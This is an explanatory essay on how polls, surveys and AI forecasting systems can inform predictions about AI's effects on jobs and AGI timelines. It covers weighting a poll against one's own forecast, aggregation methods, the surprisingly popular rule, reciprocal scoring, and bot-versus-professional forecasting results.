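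Workers' reports of their own AI use can show early whether a forecast is going wrong. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected AI to assist with 10.1% of work hours in 2030. If AI helped the 28% of workers who use it at least a few times a week with a third of their hours, the total would already be about 9%. Researchers could check this by asking the same workers how many hours AI helped with in the past week.

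Workers can report that they lost a job much more reliably than they can report why. Someone whose employer replaced half a department with software may hear only about a "restructuring", while another employer may blame AI for cuts it made because sales fell, since investors may prefer that explanation. A poll on whether AI took people's jobs therefore measures what they believe about the cause, and the true number of jobs lost to AI could be higher or lower.

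Such a poll would also miss people who would have been hired if not for AI. Suppose a firm has 100 junior employees, 30 of whom leave each year, and it normally hires 30 replacements. If AI lets it hire only 17, it ends the year with 87 junior employees, a fall of 13%, without laying anyone off. The 13 people it would otherwise have hired don't know that they missed out on a job because of AI.

Employers know their own hiring plans, so surveys of them can detect a change before it reaches the official statistics. But headlines usually give the share of firms that plan cuts, which can't be converted into a number of jobs. If 40 of 100 equal-sized firms plan to cut 5% of their staff because of AI and the other 60 plan to grow by 4%, a headline could truthfully report that 40% of employers plan to cut jobs because of AI, although total employment would rise by 0.4%. If the 40 firms were three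 times as large as the others, the same plans would reduce employment by 2%. A useful survey would ask each employer how many jobs it expects to cut, add and leave unfilled, and weight the answers by firm size.

Economists have a wider view than any one employer, but they are often unsure how large AI's effects will be. The Clark Center, which regularly polls leading US economists, has asked whether AI will substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most agreed on the direction of AI's effect on productivity but were uncertain how large the effects would be.

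Forecasts for particular occupations also leave the cause unclear. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected clerical jobs to shrink by 2030 and jobs in personal care and health to grow. But the researchers found no relationship between these forecasts and a standard measure of how much of each occupation's work language models could speed up. The economists may have been thinking about ageing, trade or older kinds of automation, or they may not have believed that speeding up work leads to job losses.

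### How fear of job loss can change the outcome

Public fear is weak evidence about how many jobs AI will eliminate, but it can affect what governments do. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say that protecting US workers should be a high priority in the government's approach to AI. They differed much more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. In March, CBS News found that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely than others to want the government to restrict AI.

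A policy can have majority support and still be unlikely to pass soon. Karger and colleagues found that 57% of the public, but only 14% of economists, supported guaranteeing a federal job to anyone who wanted one. The median economist put the chance of such a programme by the end of 2026 below 1%. Many participants thought rapid progress in AI would eventually make such programmes more likely.

Fear of AI can also change which careers people choose. If students avoid occupations they expect AI to take over, fewer young people will work in them even if employers still want to hire them. Employment would then fall in the most exposed jobs, which could look like evidence that AI had replaced workers. A survey that asked young people which careers they had ruled out, and why, would help researchers distinguish avoidance from replacement.

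Public fear of AI could reduce labour force participation even if AI replaced hardly anyone, because it could lead Congress to pass a universal basic income. The median economist in the study estimated that an income of $1,000 a month would lower participation in 2030 by two points, because some people would choose not to work. That is almost as large as the 2.2-point difference between the same economists' forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress.

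## How much should a forecaster move on seeing a poll?

Suppose a forecaster's median year for AGI is 2034, and 225 members of an online community vote in a poll whose median is 2030. Settling on a year between the two gives weight to both the forecaster's own reasoning and the voters' judgment. How far to move depends mainly on how wrong the voters could be as a group, and hardly at all on how many voted.

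### Five steps

1. Restate the question as the voters read it. If the poll just said "AGI" and the comments suggest that most people pictured AI doing any computer-based work, the forecaster should work out their own median for that milestone. Someone whose 2034 includes physical work may already agree with the voters.
2. Find out who voted. It helps to know where the link appeared, how many people saw it and what brings them to that site.
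3. Look for copying. Voters may have seen a running total, or may all have taken a date from the same famous scenario.
4. Correct for the likely lean. The forecaster estimates how many years too early or too late a group like this tends to be, and how unsure they are of that estimate.
5. Weigh the corrected result against the original forecast, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

The fifth step is simplest if the forecaster treats both dates as the centres of normal curves. Suppose the forecaster's curve has a standard deviation of 5 years, which means about two chances in three that AGI arrives between 2029 and 2039. They think this community leans two years early, so they correct the poll's result from 2030 to 2032. They aren't sure about the lean, so they give it a standard deviation of 6 years.

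The poll also has sampling error. If the votes have a standard deviation of 12 years, the average of 225 independent votes would typically be off by 12/√225 = 0.8 years. The error of a median is about 25% larger, or about one year.

Independent errors add as squares, so the poll's variance is 6² + 1² = 37 and the forecaster's is 5² = 25. The weight on the poll is then

25 / (25 + 37) = 0.40

and the new median is 2034 + 0.40 × (2032 − 2034) = 2033.2.

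This weight makes the combined estimate as precise as possible. If the poll gets weight *w*, the combined variance is (1 − *w*)² × 25 + *w*² × 37. The variance is 25 if the forecaster ignores the poll, 37 if they rely on it entirely, and lowest, at 14.9, when *w* is 25/62. The new standard deviation is therefore 3.9 years.

With ten times as many voters, the sampling error would fall to 0.3 years and the poll's weight would rise from 40.3% to 40.9%, but the new median would still be 2033.2. If copying left only 25 independent opinions among the 225 votes, the sampling error would be three years and the median would be 2033.3. The median barely moves in either case because sampling error is a small part of the poll's uncertainty. A forecaster who ignored the lean would give the poll a weight of 96% and end up at 2030.2.

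After the update, the forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 falls slightly, from 21% to 20%, even though the voters' median was 2030. This happens because the update narrows the forecaster's curve as well as moving its centre earlier. The probability of AGI by 2040 rises from 88% to 96%, so the poll's main effect is to make late dates less likely.

### Which way does the poll lean?

The lean is the hardest number to choose, and the evidence points both ways. People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to vote, so a poll's dates will tend to be earlier than those its whole community would give. But communities, and experts, have lately expected slower AI progress than has occurred. Todd recalls that many people accused him of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His forecasts for the end of 2026 turned out too low, so a reader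 who had lowered them to correct for hype would have made them less accurate.

The table shows the forecaster's new median for several assumptions about the lean.

| Assumed lean | Corrected poll | If unsure by 3 years | If unsure by 6 years | If unsure by 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years early | 2034 | 2034.0 | 2034.0 | 2034.0 |
| 2 years early | 2032 | 2032.6 | 2033.2 | 2033.7 |
| None | 2030 | 2031.1 | 2032.4 | 2033.4 |
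| 2 years late | 2028 | 2029.7 | 2031.6 | 2033.1 |

A forecaster can estimate a group's lean from its earlier polls, using only milestones whose predicted dates have passed. Few communities have such a record. Without one, an uncertainty of 6 years may be too small, since AI researchers' predictions for Millennium-type mathematics problems were off by more than two decades.

### When the poll and the forecaster saw the same news

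The calculation assumed that the forecaster's errors and the voters' errors were unrelated, which is unlikely if both relied on the same reports. With a correlation *r* between the two errors, the best weight on the poll becomes

(25 − *r* × 5 × 6.08) / (25 + 37 − 2 × *r* × 5 × 6.08)

where 6.08 is the square root of 37.

| Correlation between errors | Weight on the poll | New median | New standard deviation |
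|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2033.2 | 3.9 years |
| 0.5 | 31% | 2033.4 | 4.7 years |
| 0.8 | 5% | 2033.9 | 5.0 years |

At a correlation of about 0.82, the poll deserves no weight. As the correlation rises, the poll loses its effect on the forecaster's standard deviation sooner than its effect on their median. At 0.5, the forecaster should still move most of the way they would have moved without the correlation, but should remain almost as unsure as when they started.

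Nobody can measure this correlation for AGI, but knowing when each forecast was made helps. Suppose a forecaster moved from 2036 to 2034 after reading METR's November report on the speed-up at Anthropic, and the community's median moved from 2032 to 2030 in the same week. The forecaster should compare their new date with the community's old one, to avoid counting the report twice. Correcting 2032 for a two-year lean toward early dates gives 2034, the forecaster's own date, so they have no reason to move further.

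Voting itself can double-count shared knowledge. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) reports an experiment in which art professionals guessed the prices of 20th-century artworks. They all knew that expensive pieces are rare, so each leaned toward a low price. When shown a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time, because the vote counted the same fact about rarity once per voter.

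### Timelines are lopsided

A normal curve centred on 2034 with a standard deviation of 5 years gives an 8% chance that AGI arrived before 2027 and less than a 0.1% chance that it will arrive after 2050. Neither probability suits a forecaster who knows that AGI hasn't arrived and thinks progress could stall.

AGI timelines can't extend into the past, but they have a long tail into the future. A simple way to model this is to measure the wait from now and treat the uncertainty as a factor that multiplies it. Counting from the start of 2027, a median of 2034 is a wait of seven years. If one standard deviation means half or double the wait, there is about a two in three chance that AGI arrives between mid-2030 and 2041, and about a 4% chance that it arrives after 2050.

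On this curve the most likely year is 2031, the median is 2034 and the average is about 2036. People who publish or vote on timelines may mean any of the three. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) seven months after publication to explain that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. If half the voters in a poll give their most likely year and half give their median, the result will be earlier than if they had all given medians, even though their beliefs about AI are the same.

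The same update works with the lopsided curve, except that the forecaster averages the logarithms of the waits instead of the dates. A seven-year wait with 60% of the weight and a five-year wait with 40% give 7^0.6 × 5^0.4 = 6.1 years, or early 2033. The normal curve is good enough for the median, but estimating the chance of AGI in the next two years, or after 2050, requires the lopsided one.

### Combining probabilities

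When a poll collects probabilities, the organiser has to combine the answers into one number. Suppose three people put the chance of some event at 1%, 10% and 50%.

| Method | Result | Result if the 1% were 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.3% | 20.0% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.4% | 2.2% |

For the last method, the organiser converts each probability to odds (1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1), multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability.

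The mean makes sense when the three people have different theories and any of them could be right. If each theory has a one-in-three chance of being correct, the event's probability is 20.3%. This is often the case with AGI, where one person thinks current methods will produce it and another thinks they can't.

The geometric mean of odds suits people who share a theory but read the evidence differently. Unlike the mean, it gives the same result whether new evidence arrives before or after the organiser combines the answers. If a discovery doubles everybody's odds and the three people update first, their answers become 2.0%, 18.2% and 66.7%, with a mean of 28.9%. If the organiser averages first and then doubles the odds, the result is 33.8%. The geometric mean gives 17.2% in both cases.

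Its weakness, shown in the last column of the table, is that one person who types a tiny number drags the result down, and one who types 0% makes it zero. That rules it out for an open poll, where some people type 0% to mean "I doubt it". The median is safest there, since a few careless or mischievous voters can barely move it. When Metaculus combines forecasters into a team, it uses a median for yes-or-no questions and averages people's whole probability curves for questions with a numerical answer.

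All three methods give a result between the lowest and highest answers, which can be wrong when people know different things. If three people start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%, someone with all three pieces would multiply the odds, (7/3)³, and get 93%. If the three had found the same piece of evidence, the right answer would be 70%. Most timeline voters are probably much closer to sharing the same evidence.

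### Asking what people expect

Election pollsters usually ask people how they intend to vote, but a few surveys have also asked who they think will win. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compared the two questions using American surveys that asked the same people both. Across 345 state-level presidential races between 1952 and 2008, the candidate most respondents expected to win did so in 81% of races, while the candidate most intended to vote for won in 69%. The two questions pointed to different candidates in 77 races, and the expected winner won 60 of them.

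The average state sample had only 38 people, so counting voting intentions could produce large random errors. When asked who will win, people also draw on what they know about friends, family and colleagues. Rothschild and Wolfers calculated that voters answered as though each had polled twenty friends. This wider knowledge also makes a skewed sample less harmful, because a Republican can notice that their neighbours are voting Democrat.

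People's hopes still affected their answers. About 69% of those planning to vote Democrat and 73% of those planning to vote Republican expected their candidate to carry their state. Rothschild and Wolfers think much of this pattern comes from people having friends who vote as they do.

The expectation question was less accurate far from election day. In a second collection of polls, which covered several countries, it was right 83% of the time within 90 days of the vote but only 48% of the time more than 180 days ahead, when the intention question was right 63% of the time. Most of that failure came from two Australian elections, which supplied 86 of the 205 early polls. Expectations were right in only 24% of those 86 polls. In the other 119, expectations were right about 65% of the time and intentions about 61%.

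An AI poll should therefore ask "When do you expect this?" and either leave out "Should it happen?" or ask it separately. But the advantage Rothschild and Wolfers found for questions about expectations came from people knowing different things, and very little of what shaped voters' expectations was common to everyone in a race. Nearly the reverse is true of AGI, since most respondents have read the same news and have no neighbours who are building it. Questions about things respondents see for themselves, such as "Will your team hire fewer junior staff next year?", should work better because they draw on knowledge that isn't in the news.

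### Asking what others will say

Prelec and colleagues asked people for their own answer and for the share of others they thought would agree. Their rule is to pick the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

They explain it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a big, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people actually say yes, and 90% would if Philadelphia were the capital. Voters don't know which is the case, so their predictions of the share who will say yes average somewhere in between, perhaps 75%. The actual share is 60%, so "no", the right answer, is more popular than predicted. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that most others don't, and their predictions reflect this.

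On 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted near-even splits, so their predictions gave the rule little information.

Suppose 40% of voters say yes to "AGI by 2030?" but voters predicted, on average, that 25% would. "Yes" is then surprisingly popular, and some of the 40% may know something. The rule needs voters who judge one another's views well. On a forum where sceptics rarely post, members may predict 70% yes and find 55%, which makes "no" surprisingly popular even if the sceptics have no better evidence. Voters can also cheat by giving a falsely low prediction for the answer they favour. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding accurate predictions to discourage this. Their tests used only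 questions whose answers somebody could already know.

Reciprocal scoring, a related idea for questions that nobody can settle for decades, pays forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the best guess at their answer is the most accurate answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring* on questions whose outcomes they could check. Forecasters paid this way were as accurate as those paid for predicting the outcomes themselves, and both groups beat a control group. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the method for long-range scenarios and for judging how insightful people's explanations are.

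Reciprocal scoring pays people for matching the other team's answer, which gives them a reason to keep unusual knowledge to themselves. Someone with private evidence that an event is 40% likely, who expects the other team to answer 10%, earns most by answering 10%. The "surprisingly popular" rule is designed to find that person. Reciprocal scoring also can't correct a mistake that all the teams share. By the end of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters agreed more closely on a date around 2060 for advanced AI, and a team that predicted 2060 for its rivals would have been paid even if that date was wrong.

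### Asking again, and asking about next year

Asking the same people twice measures change much better than asking two different groups. If individual votes have a standard deviation of 12 years, the averages of two separate samples of 100 people will typically differ by about 1.7 years through chance alone. If the same 100 people answer both times, and their individual changes have a standard deviation of 5 years, the chance error in the average change is only about half a year. Any bias that stays the same between the two polls also cancels out.

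A poll should include some questions that resolve within months. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* was possible only because the organisers had included questions with early deadlines. Comparing the group's answers with the outcomes shows whether it tends to predict events too early or too late, which the forecaster had to guess in the fourth step.

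The easiest way to improve a poll is to hide the total from each person until they have voted. Metaculus likewise hides the professionals' forecasts in its contests between people and AI systems, so that the bots can't copy them.

### Asking an AI instead

Forecasters can now also ask an AI system for a forecast. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the xAI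 and Google DeepMind entries.

By May, AI systems had matched superforecasters on the benchmark's questions about data series, such as share prices and economic statistics. That is less surprising, because those questions mostly involve looking up past values. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions too.

The superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute says this adjustment gets less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some "market" questions are really data questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems rely on market prices. It has a commercial interest in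 the result, but its point about copying prices is fair. Copying alone wouldn't explain Cassi's slight edge over the market price, though.

Metaculus runs a more direct test in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of bots answer the same questions before the outcomes are known. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

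| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

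The summer results also show that adding weaker forecasters made the combined forecast worse. The ten best bots together scored −0.26, and all 274 together scored −12.08. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and teams of thirty or more did clearly worse. Suppose ten good forecasters say 70% and 264 poor ones hover around 50%. The average is 50.7%, so the ten good forecasters barely affect it. Metaculus picked its best bots by their scores on a separate set of questions. A straw poll has no such scores, so its organiser can't tell which ten voters to listen to.

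### When a poll is worth running

A poll of forum members now adds little on a question with a clear outcome in the next few months, because a forecaster can use an AI system instead. Alexander notes that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and he thinks general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that an AI model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

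According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (such as how likely an event is if a law passes) than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year ago. The experts he spoke to still expected the best human forecasters to be ahead.

They have also been too slow about AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Metaculus may add to this kind of error by telling its own bots, in their standard instructions, that good forecasters favour the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sound for elections and treaties, but it will push a forecast too low in a field that keeps speeding up. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think AI is a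 special case, and one bad year of related surprises can't settle the question.

A poll can add to what a forecaster knows about AI progress if it reaches people who see the work up close. It can also collect facts that no AI system can look up, such as how much of last week's work people handed to AI. To learn what a community believes, a forecaster has to ask its members.

Before running a poll, the organiser can write down what they would do with each possible result. In the example with a two-year lean, a poll median of 2028 would move the forecaster to 2032.4, and a median of 2040 would move them to 2037.2. If both forecasts would lead to the same plans, the poll isn't worth the eleven hours that 225 people would spend on it at three minutes each.
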